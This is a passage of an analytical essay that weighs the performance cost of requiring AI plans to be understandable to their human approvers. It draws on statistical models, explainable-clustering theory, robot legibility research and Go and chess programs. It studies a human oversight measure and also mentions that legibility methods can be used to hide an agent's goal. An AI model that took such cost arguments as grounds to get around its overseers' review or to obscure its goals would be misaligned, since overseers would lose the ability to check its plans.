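| 90% | €1 million | −€30,000 |
| 90% | €10 million | +€510,000 |
| 99% | €10 million | −€39,000 |
| 99% | €100 million | +€501,000 |

A human veto is a bad way to filter hotel reviews when the AI is better at it than people, but it could be worthwhile at a nuclear plant, where the harm from one mistake can far outweigh the benefits of many good decisions. Fear of rare, expensive mistakes is also part of why banks have people review their models. As AI gets more reliable, a veto has to prevent bigger losses to be worth keeping, unless the reviewers also get better at telling good plans from bad.

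The Hoogovens operators could overrule the computer but lacked the understanding to do it well, so they sometimes wanted to intervene for no reason and sometimes failed to intervene when they should have. Owners can test whether their reviewers are any better by slipping some plans known to be faulty and some known to be good in among the AI's proposals, then counting how many of each the reviewers reject.

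## When the cost rises or falls as the search widens

A more capable AI can search through more plans, so the best plan it finds should get better. The best plan that people can understand may get better too. The cost of allowing only understandable plans is the difference in quality between these two plans, and a few simple models show when it grows and when it shrinks.

### Plans as random draws

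Suppose the value of each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and people are as likely to understand a good plan as a bad one. Measure values in standard deviations above the average plan. The expected value of the best plan then depends only on how many plans there are:

| Plans the AI finds | Plans people understand | Best plan | Best understandable plan | Cost |
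|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 4.86 | 2.51 | 2.35 |

If one standard deviation in plan value is worth €100,000 to the furniture company, the requirement costs it €73,000 when the AI finds 1,000 plans and the directors understand a tenth of them. With a million plans, the cost falls to €48,000 if they still understand a tenth, but rises to €235,000 if they understand only 100.

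The cost falls in the second row because very good plans are extremely rare under a bell curve. Going from 10 plans to 100 raises the expected maximum by almost a full standard deviation, but going from 100,000 to a million raises it by only 0.48. Directors who understand a tenth of the plans always miss the gain from the last tenfold increase, and that gain shrinks as the search widens.

The third row could describe people who can only follow short plans. If every step offers ten options, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 1,000,000 six-step plans. Directors who can follow only two steps understand 100 plans, however many steps the AI can handle.

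With a million plans, the cost would get back up to 0.73 only if the number the directors could understand fell to 32,000, or about 3%. So the share of plans that people understand can fall quite a bit as the search widens without raising the cost.

### When a few plans are worth far more than the rest

A bell curve may be the wrong shape. A handful of inventions or start-ups often earn more than all the others put together, and a Pareto distribution describes such cases better. With an exponent of 2, the chance that a plan is worth more than v is:

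P(V > v) = (m/v)²

Each time the value doubles, plans worth at least that much become four times as rare. Under a bell curve, the best plans become rare much faster. The expected maximum of n draws is about m√(πn), where m is the lowest value a plan can have. An owner who understands a tenth of the plans can therefore expect the best of those to be worth √0.1, or about 32%, of the best plan overall, however many plans there are.

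If m is €1,000, the best of 1,000 plans is worth about €56,000 on average, and the best understandable one about €18,000. With a million plans, the best is worth about €1.77 million and the best understandable one about €560,000. The percentage lost is the same in both cases, but the loss in euros grows from about €38,000 to €1.2 million. If people still understand only 100 of the million plans, the best of those is worth about 1% as much as the best plan overall.

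An owner who understands a share s of the plans keeps s^(1/a) of the expected maximum, where a is the exponent, so a lower exponent means a larger loss. An owner who understands a tenth of the plans keeps 46% of the expected maximum when a is 3 and 22% when a is 1.5.

In both models, the best plan has a one in ten chance of being among the tenth that people understand, in which case the owner loses nothing by requiring a plan people understand. Otherwise, the size of the loss depends on the shape of the distribution.

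### When better plans are harder to understand

So far, we have assumed that a plan's value is unrelated to whether people can understand it. On the handicap view, the best plans are the ones people can't follow. Even then, the cost doesn't always grow as the search widens.

Suppose again that the value of plans follows a bell curve, but that people have about a 6% chance of understanding an average plan, and that this chance falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every standard deviation of value. They then understand roughly a tenth of all plans, but only about one in 900 of those that are four standard deviations above average. Multiplying a bell curve by this exponential gives another bell curve of the same width, centered one standard deviation lower. The cost is therefore one standard deviation higher than before, but it still falls as the search widens, from 1.73 with 1,000 plans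 to 1.48 with a million.

The trend reverses only if the chance of understanding falls faster than this. Suppose people understand every below-average plan, and their chance of understanding a plan v standard deviations above average is e^(−v²/2). That chance is 61% at one standard deviation, 14% at two and 1% at three. The above-average plans they understand then follow a narrower bell curve, and the cost rises from 1.02 with 1,000 plans to 1.47 with a million. If people can't understand any plan above some fixed value, the cost eventually grows by as much as the best plan improves.

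If plan values follow a Pareto distribution, a milder decline in understanding is enough to shrink the share of value kept as the search widens. Suppose m is 1 and people have a 1/v chance of understanding a plan of value v, so they are half as likely to understand a plan worth twice as much. They then understand two-thirds of all plans, but they keep only about 21% of the best plan's value when the search covers 1,000 plans, and about 7% when it covers a million.

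These models leave out several complications. A million warehouse plans might be 1,000 ideas with 1,000 small variations each, and if a plan's value depends mostly on the idea, the AI has effectively made only about 1,000 draws. The directors would then lose little if they understood one good version of each idea, much as they lose little when a Rashomon set contains a simple model. A better AI may also find new kinds of plans, beyond making more draws from the same distribution, and people may understand a very different share of those new plans. The models also assume that the AI knows each plan's true value, so they ignore the tendency to pick overestimated plans.

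### The price of explainable clustering

Mathematicians have proved how much worse a rule of this kind can make the results in one well-studied problem. A company wants to sort its customers into k groups, or clusters, of similar customers. Each customer is a list of numbers, such as age, income and distance from the shop. Each group has a center, and the cost of a clustering is the total distance from the customers to their centers. In the k-medians version, the distance is the sum of the differences in each number. In the k-means version, it is the square of the straight-line distance, so a few customers in the wrong group can raise the cost much more.

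The best clustering may depend on all the numbers at once in ways that are hard to describe. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, therefore required a small decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one number with a threshold, such as "Is the customer over 40?", and each of the k endpoints is one cluster. Nobody has to answer more than k − 1 questions to find out where a customer belongs. The price of explainability is a ratio for the worst possible dataset:

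price = (cost of the best clustering from a tree) / (cost of the best clustering of any kind)

A price of 1 means that the tree loses nothing.

For example, suppose 20 customers answer ten yes-or-no questions. Ten of them say yes exactly once, each to a different question, and the other ten say no exactly once, each to a different question. The natural clusters are the customers who mostly say no and those who mostly say yes. Each customer differs from the center of their cluster on one question, so the k-medians cost is 20. A tree with two endpoints can split on only one question, and any choice of question puts one customer from each group in the wrong cluster. Those two customers differ from their new centers on nine questions each, while the other 18 still differ on one. The cost is now 36, or 1.8 times as high.

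Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters the price can't exceed 2 for k-medians or 4 for k-means. They also showed that it must grow with the number of clusters for some datasets. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, settled the k-medians case almost completely. The price is at most 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1), and no method can do much better in the worst case when k is large:

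| Clusters | Highest possible price for k-medians |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | at most 3.83 |
| 100 | at most 6.18 |
| 1,000 | at most 8.48 |

A simple method achieves this guarantee on average. It starts from a good unrestricted clustering and picks thresholds at random from those that separate at least two of the centers, until every center has its own endpoint. Choosing thresholds more carefully can give worse results. Dasgupta and colleagues found a dataset on which ID3, a standard method for building decision trees, produces an arbitrarily bad clustering.

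For k-means, the price grows much faster. In the worst case, it is at least proportional to k and at most proportional to k ln ln k. The ln ln k factor is only about 1.9 for 1,000 clusters, so mathematicians know the growth rate fairly well but not the exact price. *SpEx* (2025) lists the bounds given here for each version as the best known.

In the worst case, then, the price of requiring a tree rises with the number of clusters, even though the tree may grow too. But the price is a ratio, while the cost of the requirement is a difference. More clusters also bring every customer closer to a center, so even at a price of 8, the difference could be very small.

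The price is usually lower on real data than in the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that it stays close to 1, even with many clusters, when the clusters are far enough apart and contain few outliers, though more clusters require more separation. It is harder to tell in advance whether a dataset will have a low price. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a tree whose cost is within about half of ln k times that of the best tree. An owner may therefore end up with a tree that exceeds the theoretical price because nobody can find the best one.

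AI can help with that search. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent's proof that a method without random choices can match the k-medians guarantee when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. So a better AI may find better explainable options as well as better inscrutable ones.

The price also depends on what people count as explainable. Anyone can follow the rule "count the yeses" in the example above, but Dasgupta and colleagues' definition excludes it because it isn't a tree of single questions. *SpEx* mentions a looser definition under which a tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, at a price of 1, though the tree is then arguably harder to understand.

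### How much cleverer a rival has to be

A competitor can also exploit someone whose strategies are simple. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1993), Ben-Porath asked how complex a player has to be to exploit a simpler one, and the answer is surprisingly reassuring for the simpler player.

The players repeatedly play the same zero-sum game, in which whatever one wins, the other loses. Each uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. The number of states measures how complex the strategy is.

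In the game of odds and evens, for example, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. If both choose at random, each wins half the time. But a machine with n states that plays against a fixed opponent eventually repeats itself, and a rival who works out the pattern can win every round from then on.

The simple player can protect itself by choosing a random sequence of n moves before the game starts and repeating it forever. A rival needs enough states to tell the 2ⁿ possible sequences apart and respond to each one. Ben-Porath proved that if the rival's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n, even if it grows as fast as n¹⁰⁰, its advantage disappears as n grows, and each player gets about what they would get from playing the game once.

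An exponentially larger rival can win. Ben-Porath's winning machine plays the best response to one possible opponent, switches to another if that one turns out to be wrong, and eventually reaches the right one. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives the size needed for this game. A machine with about 2ⁿ states, times a much more slowly growing factor, can beat every n-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds, and no machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states can.

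A machine with 40 bits of memory, for example, has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. To beat every such machine, a rival needs at least a trillion bits of memory, or well over 100 gigabytes. If the simpler machines have 100 bits each, no one could build a computer big enough to beat them all.

If business worked like this, owners who kept to strategies they understood would have little to fear, because a randomized strategy is easy to understand even though nobody can predict its moves. But real competition may not fit the model, for several reasons.

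The model's most important limitation is that it restricts how complex a strategy can be but ignores how hard it is to find a good one. Ben-Porath points out this difference and assumes that players can consider every strategy up to the complexity limit. That assumption is harmless in odds and evens, where the right mixture is obvious. In chess, at least one side has a strategy that would never lose, even to a superhuman program, but no person can find it.

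The two players also have a fixed list of moves, whereas a comprehension requirement takes away moves that a rival can still use. Being unpredictable won't make up for losing those moves.

Only the long-run average counts in the model, so a player can lose the first million rounds without harm, but a company would go bankrupt long before then. Most competition also isn't zero-sum, since two companies can both profit from a growing market or both lose from a price war. Ben-Porath's results for other games are only estimates. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that outside zero-sum games, a player generally can't count on gaining from an opponent who isn't random enough. So the model probably understates the handicap in rich domains, but in some markets a rival's extra complexity may help even less than it does in odds and evens.

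### Doing what people expect, or explaining

The models so far treat understanding as something that a plan either allows or doesn't. Researchers in robotics often let a robot trade it off against efficiency. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an explicable plan is one that is close to what an observer expects. The robot picks the plan with the lowest total of:

cost of the plan + penalty for its distance from the nearest expected plan

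The distance between the two plans can be the share of actions they don't have in common, or the difference between the situations they pass through. People can also teach the robot what counts as strange. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) used people's ratings to learn a measure of distance for a simulated car and a delivery robot. People then found the robot's explicable plans closer to what they expected than its optimal ones.

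Suppose a robot in the furniture warehouse has to fetch a table. The manager expects it to pick up the table, drive along the main aisle and put the table down, which takes 10 minutes. The robot's model of the warehouse includes a loading-bay door that now opens automatically, so it could take a shortcut and finish in 6. The two plans contain four different actions in total and share two of them, so the distance between the plans is 0.5. If the penalty is 10 minutes times the distance, the shortcut scores 6 + 5 = 11 and the main aisle scores 10, so the robot takes the main aisle and wastes 4 minutes.

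The robot could instead tell the manager about the door. If that takes 1 minute, the first trip takes 7 minutes in total, and the manager will expect the shortcut from then on. Without the explanation, the penalty keeps the robot in the main aisle on every trip. Over 100 trips, the main aisle takes 1,000 minutes, while explaining once and using the shortcut takes 601.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, measured this trade-off with 27 people who judged a rescue robot's routes through a damaged building. Their maps were out of date, because rubble had blocked some passages and collapsed walls had opened others. On average, the three kinds of plans looked like this:

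| Kind of plan | Facts the robot explains | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with an explanation | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable, without an explanation | 0 | 16 |

The robot nearly tripled the cost of its plan by doing what people expected. Explaining two or three changes to the map would have avoided this. The averages come from different sets of routes, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. If they described a single problem, the optimal plan would be best whenever one unit of plan cost mattered more than half as much as explaining one fact. Doing what people expect would be best only if a unit of plan cost mattered less than about 13% as much, for instance because the robot could barely communicate.

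Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best one on their own map. They lost only a few points for asking and many for approving an impossible plan, so some of them were probably being careful. But the result also suggests that people don't always recognize the best plan, even when they have all the facts they need.

Finding the shortest explanation gets harder as the robot's knowledge differs more from people's expectations. In one problem with a robot bartender, the program took 19 seconds to consider two differences and 93 minutes to consider ten. The robot can still use its plan after the delay, but a much more capable AI might know thousands of things that its owner doesn't, which could make the delay far longer.

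### Plans that reveal their goal

A legible plan makes it easy to tell what the robot is trying to do. A robot reaching for one of two cups on a table might swing its arm out to the side early on, so that nobody thinks it is reaching for the other cup. Such a plan may not be explicable, since people may have expected the arm to move in a straight line. Legibility also isn't enough to satisfy a comprehension requirement, since someone may know that the AI is trying to move the warehouse without knowing why the new site is better.

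Legible planning does show what can happen when a machine searches more widely for plans that people can read. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated 50, 100 or 200 plans for each of a range of standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A simulated observer then guessed the goal from the actions it saw. The program picked the plan with the best score, which rewarded legibility and subtracted a penalty for length. On average, these were the lengths of the chosen plans compared with the shortest ones:

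| Penalty for length | 50 plans | 100 plans | 200 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| Small (0.01) | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Larger (0.1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, a wider search made the chosen plans more legible but also much longer. In the block-stacking problems, some plans were about six times as long as necessary, because the robot could keep making its goal clearer by going in loops. With the larger penalty, the plans were as short as possible but only 1% or 2% more legible.

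This can't happen in the same way under a comprehension requirement, because the AI picks the best plan that passes, not the easiest one to understand. If a wider search finds more plans that people can understand, the best of them can only get better or stay the same. An owner who rewards the AI for being as easy to understand as possible may get worse plans as the AI gets better at searching. It seems wiser to set a standard for how understandable a plan must be and let the AI choose the most valuable plan that meets it.

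Legibility can also make up for the time it takes when somebody acts on it. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of agents that had to collect food on a grid. Only the leader knew which item came next, and neither agent could pick one up alone. The leader took either the most efficient route or a legible one, which kept away from the other items so that the follower could guess the target sooner. In 250 simulations for each of seven grid sizes, the teams with a legible leader generally finished at least as quickly as the others, because the leader's detours saved the follower from going the wrong way.

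Researchers are now building legibility into how agents learn. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) adds a training penalty for actions that could make an observer mistake one policy for another. For example, an agent that prefers cells of one color should learn to avoid the other colors. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans a robot's movements in front of several observers and covers both legible and illegible motion. Methods that make a goal clear can also be used to hide it, so an owner would want to know whom the AI is trying to inform.

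## What superhuman game play and engineering design show

Chess and Go provide some evidence of how often people fail to understand a machine's best plan and how much they lose by rejecting it, which we can't learn from formal models. Programs have been far better than people at both games for years, and experts have studied many of their strangest moves. Both games also have a clear goal, so there is no dispute about what the program's owner wanted.

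### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players normally play shoulder hits on the fourth line, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath it. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators.

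AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in thousands of expert games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play any move. Google put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search and its practice against itself gave the move a high value.

Experts soon explained move 37. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) discussed it on the day of the game. On move 15, AlphaGo had threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, which professionals usually do much later. Move 37 worked with that stone and another one to make the early threat worthwhile, and AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in the area. Six months later, DeepMind published much longer commentaries on the match by the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (American Go E-Journal). In 2019, AI Sensei, a website for reviewing Go games, ran the position through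 a later program, KataGo, which would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

So move 37 was surprising, but people were later able to explain it. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely people were to choose the move, not how likely they were to understand it. Lee himself played a move with the same estimate, move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A panel of professionals who had to approve AlphaGo's moves within a few minutes might well have rejected move 37, but they would probably have approved it if they'd had a day.

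The commentators had an advantage, though, because they knew the move came from a program that was winning, so they looked for reasons why it was good. People who look hard enough can find reasons for a bad move too, and superhuman Go programs do make bad moves. KataGo's agreement is better evidence that the move was sound, but it doesn't prove that the commentators found the right reasons.

Experts could sometimes explain a move only in part. Commenting in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* on a game AlphaGo played against itself, Fan assures readers that one of White's moves isn't a misprint. He also asked Gu and Zhou about a strange exchange of moves in the opening, and they told him it was unusual but didn't lose anything. That doesn't explain why the program preferred the exchange to a normal move. A strict comprehension requirement would exclude such a move, but a looser one might allow it.

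### Chess endings that nobody can explain

Endgame tables, like the one behind Kenneth Thompson's chess program, contain better examples of moves that stay unexplained. A computer builds such a table backwards, starting with every checkmate position. It marks the positions from which a player can reach one of those, then the positions where every possible reply leads to a loss, and continues until there is nothing left to mark. The result is a perfect guide to every position with a small number of pieces.

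Tables now cover all chess endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The seven-piece tables take up about 17 terabytes, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, part of the documentation for Stockfish, a leading chess program.

In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a chess position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 perfect moves to win a piece. For most of those moves, the pieces seem to move aimlessly around the board. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through them and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. Nobody seems to have found a set of ideas that would let a person play this ending well.

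But people have learned other endings from tables. Walter Browne, a six-time US champion, bet that he could beat Thompson's program with a queen against its rook. He had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He failed the first time, studied the ending for a couple of weeks, then tried again and won the rook on the 50th move. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of practical advice based on what he worked out from tables.

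A chess program would probably lose little strength if it couldn't use table moves that nobody understands. According to Stockfish's documentation, tables make the program only slightly stronger in ordinary play. They cover only positions with few pieces, and most games are decided before then. The program can also usually find a good move by searching, and the 50-move rule turns the longest wins into draws. The best examples of moves beyond human understanding therefore add little over a whole game of chess, though people in another field might need moves like these every day.

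### What Stockfish gained from a neural network

Chess programs look ahead through millions of positions and score the ones where they stop. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this score with a formula that experts had written by hand, using familiar features such as extra pieces and king safety. In a simplified version, an extra pawn might be worth +1.0, a well-placed rook +0.3 and an exposed king −0.6, for a total of +0.7. A chess player could read the formula and argue about whether 0.3 was too much for the rook.

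In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that calculates the score from where the pieces are on the board. It learned from the scores that searches had given to millions of positions. The numbers inside the network don't correspond to chess concepts in any obvious way, so people can't read it as they could the formula.

The developers and other testers have measured the difference in playing strength several times:

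| Date | Comparison | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Network against formula, in fast games | 93 and 89 |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 (network) against Stockfish 11 (formula) | About 130 |
| July 2023 | Stockfish with and without the last traces of the formula | About 2 |
| August 2023 | Developers' estimate of how much weaker the formula was | About 250 |
| March 2025 | Stockfish 16 with the network and with the formula | 295 |

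Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the two results from August 2020, which come from 100,000 games in total. A lead of 93 points means the network scored about 63% against the formula, counting a draw as half a point. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports the next figure, which includes other improvements. The Stockfish team credits both the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

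By 2023 Stockfish used the formula only when one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough score was good enough. The developers had hoped the formula would give them ideas for improving the network, but this "did not materialize", according to NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*. The formula made up about a quarter of the code, so they deleted it, even though this made the program about 2 points weaker. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, was still up to 27 points stronger than the one before.

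The last figure in the table comes from *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025). Stefan Pohl, who runs a rating list for chess programs, had the formula version play 14,000 games against 14 other programs. A lead of 295 points means an expected score of about 85%.

The gap's growth from about 90 points to almost 300 in a few years gives only limited support to the view that requiring understandability sacrifices more performance over time. The comparison isn't quite fair to the formula, because the developers stopped improving it in 2020. Another forum member, Jörg Oster, also objected that Stockfish 16's search had been designed to work with the network and might not suit the formula.

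There is some evidence for Oster's objection. Before the developers removed the formula, a commenter in *Classical Stockfish* predicted that better search would help whichever method produced the scores, but three years of work on the search made the formula version only 14 points stronger on Pohl's list. The last version from before the network is rated 3,470, and Stockfish 16 with the formula is rated 3,484. A user quoted in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* put the gain at 30 to 40 points in blitz games. If the developers had spent those years on a program built around the formula, they would probably have improved it much more.

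Stockfish gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, so a gap of 295 points corresponds to less than four years of progress at that rate. The figures also come from different kinds of tests, and the Stockfish project warns that ratings based on different opponents are hard to compare. The gap has almost certainly grown, but nobody knows how much of the growth came from the network's advantages and how much from neglect of the formula.

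More importantly, these figures don't measure what people lose by insisting on moves they understand. Someone could memorize the whole formula and still not know why Stockfish plays a particular move, because the choice depends on the millions of positions it searched. Stockfish 11 had no network, and its developers estimated that it could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Many of its moves must have been too deep for people to find or follow. The version with the network, meanwhile, often plays moves that any beginner understands, such as recapturing a piece.

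The 295 points therefore estimate the loss from using an interpretable model, but the comprehension requirement applies to plans. Researchers could measure the requirement's effect in chess by letting a strong player veto every move that still made no sense after a good explanation, then counting how many more games the program lost. There don't seem to be any published results from such a test with a modern program.

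### Strong play that stays close to human play

Researchers have tested a related restriction, making a program prefer the moves that people would play. The best-known human-like chess program is Maia, developed by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Each version learned from roughly 10 million games on the website Lichess to predict the moves of players at one skill level. It plays what a person at that level seems likely to play, without looking ahead.

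Maia predicts people's moves well but plays worse than strong players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, write that the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, except in very fast games. People at that level calculate a few moves ahead, while Maia only imitates the moves they choose.

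Jacob and colleagues added a search that balances two aims. The program tries to win, but it pays a penalty for moving away from what people would do. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If π(a) is the program's probability of playing move a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would play it, the program maximizes:

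expected result − λ × the sum over all moves of π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and a small one lets it do whatever it expects to work best. The solution is simple. The program plays each move with a probability proportional to:

τ(a) × e^(expected result of a / λ)

Suppose people play a normal move half the time, and it wins 50% of games. A surprising move would win 55%, but, as with move 37, people play it only once in 10,000 games. If λ is 0.1, the program plays the normal move about 3,000 times as often as the surprising one. If λ is 0.01, it still plays the normal move about 34 times as often. But if λ is 0.005, it plays the surprising move more than four times as often as the normal one. The restriction therefore allows strange moves, but the stranger a move is, the bigger its advantage must be for the program to play it often.

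This formula is the one that the researchers used for the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go they used an ordinary search method that has a similar effect. They let it look at only 50 positions or so per move, and measured how often its favorite move matched what a person had played:

| Model | Without search | With the best search setting |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
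| Maia, players rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Maia, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go model, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The search also made the models much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of their games against the same model without search and still predicted people's moves better than it did. So models can become stronger and more human-like together, at least at first. This is probably because good players plan ahead, so a program that plans a little resembles them more than one that doesn't plan.

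When the pull towards human play was too weak, accuracy fell again. At the weakest setting tested, the strongest Maia model matched people's moves 52.4% of the time, less often than without search. A program that is much better than people has to play some moves that people wouldn't, so there must be a trade-off between strength and human-like play at that level, which these experiments didn't reach.

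In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. The researchers used a version without conversation. A program with a fairly strong pull towards human play predicted people's orders as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker pull, the program scored about 5% more than a similar search with no pull, and also predicted people's orders better. In another test, the researchers drew the seven players for each game at random from a pool of eight programs. The program with the weak pull averaged 32.9% of the points and the runner-up averaged 31.3%, a lead small enough to be luck.

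The case for human-like play in Diplomacy became stronger in 2022. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues entered two programs that used the same idea in a tournament with 62 people. Both programs scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games.

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess, success depends on the other players, who may work against someone whose moves they find strange. Businesses often face similar situations. A warehouse plan that suppliers and drivers can anticipate might work better than a cleverer one that confuses them, so keeping to familiar plans could sacrifice very little performance.

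However, human-like moves aren't the same as understandable ones. People rarely play a move like move 37, but they could understand it. They also repeat blunders that nobody can give a good reason for. A rule against unfamiliar moves would exclude some good plans that people could learn to understand, and it would allow some bad ones.

### What became of human-computer chess teams

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. Playing this way, he drew a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

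In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong programs, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which program to consult and which lines to examine more deeply.

Cramton and Stephen succeeded in this tournament because they had a better procedure for comparing the computers' suggestions. They weren't strong enough players to understand grandmaster chess better than the grandmasters did. People often cite the tournament as evidence that human understanding adds something to a machine, but in Wei Dai's terms it was a success for evaluable moves.

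The advantage of such teams has shrunk as programs have improved. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. People may no longer contribute anything, or programs may now make so few mistakes that even a useful human contribution can't change the result. Either way, people who overrule a program because they don't understand its move are much more likely to make things worse today than in 2005.

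None of these competitions required the human partner to understand a move before playing it. Teams could follow a program's advice whenever they trusted it, so their results show only how much people can add when they're free to defer to the program.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Requiring that people understand a program's moves rules out fewer of its best ones if people can learn the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

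They found the ideas in AlphaZero's neural network, which represents every position as a long list of numbers. The method had several steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and collected positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves with worse sequences that its search had also considered.
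3. They looked for a direction in the network's numbers that separated the good sequence from the bad ones. If z⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the good sequence and z⁻ the list for the matching position in a bad one, the direction v has to satisfy v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.
4. Of all the directions that work, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which keeps most of its entries at or near zero.

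They call such a direction a concept. It might stand for something like gaining space while limiting the opponent's pieces, but the method doesn't produce a name for it.

Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained this "student" on some examples and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 17 or 18 were left.

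The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, with some of its calculations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it:

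| Grandmaster | Puzzles seen | Gain in percentage points | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 42 | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 36 | 25 | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 36 | 16 | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward, then brought it back after the opponent chased it away with a pawn. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. But with the pawn on its new square, White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", found none of the four moves for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

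Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the ideas behind it, then chose a different move in a later puzzle. The researchers concluded that this player hadn't learned the concept.

The percentages make the gains look more precise than they are. They are consistent with the first three players each getting 12 puzzles before the lesson and 12 after, and the fourth getting 16 each time. If so, the first player would have solved five more puzzles after the lesson, the second three more, the third two more and the fourth one more. Together, the four players would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That improvement is unlikely to be pure luck, but the later puzzles may have been easier.

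The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement might have come just from getting used to puzzles where the answer is a strange, quiet move. The researchers did make this comparison for the student program, which improved much more when they trained it on examples of a concept than on random positions.

The filtering limits what we can learn from the study about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. It removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts before any person saw them, including those that even another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. The grandmasters' results therefore don't show whether people could understand those concepts. Some of the removed candidates applied to only one position, so the 97.6% isn't a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never understand.

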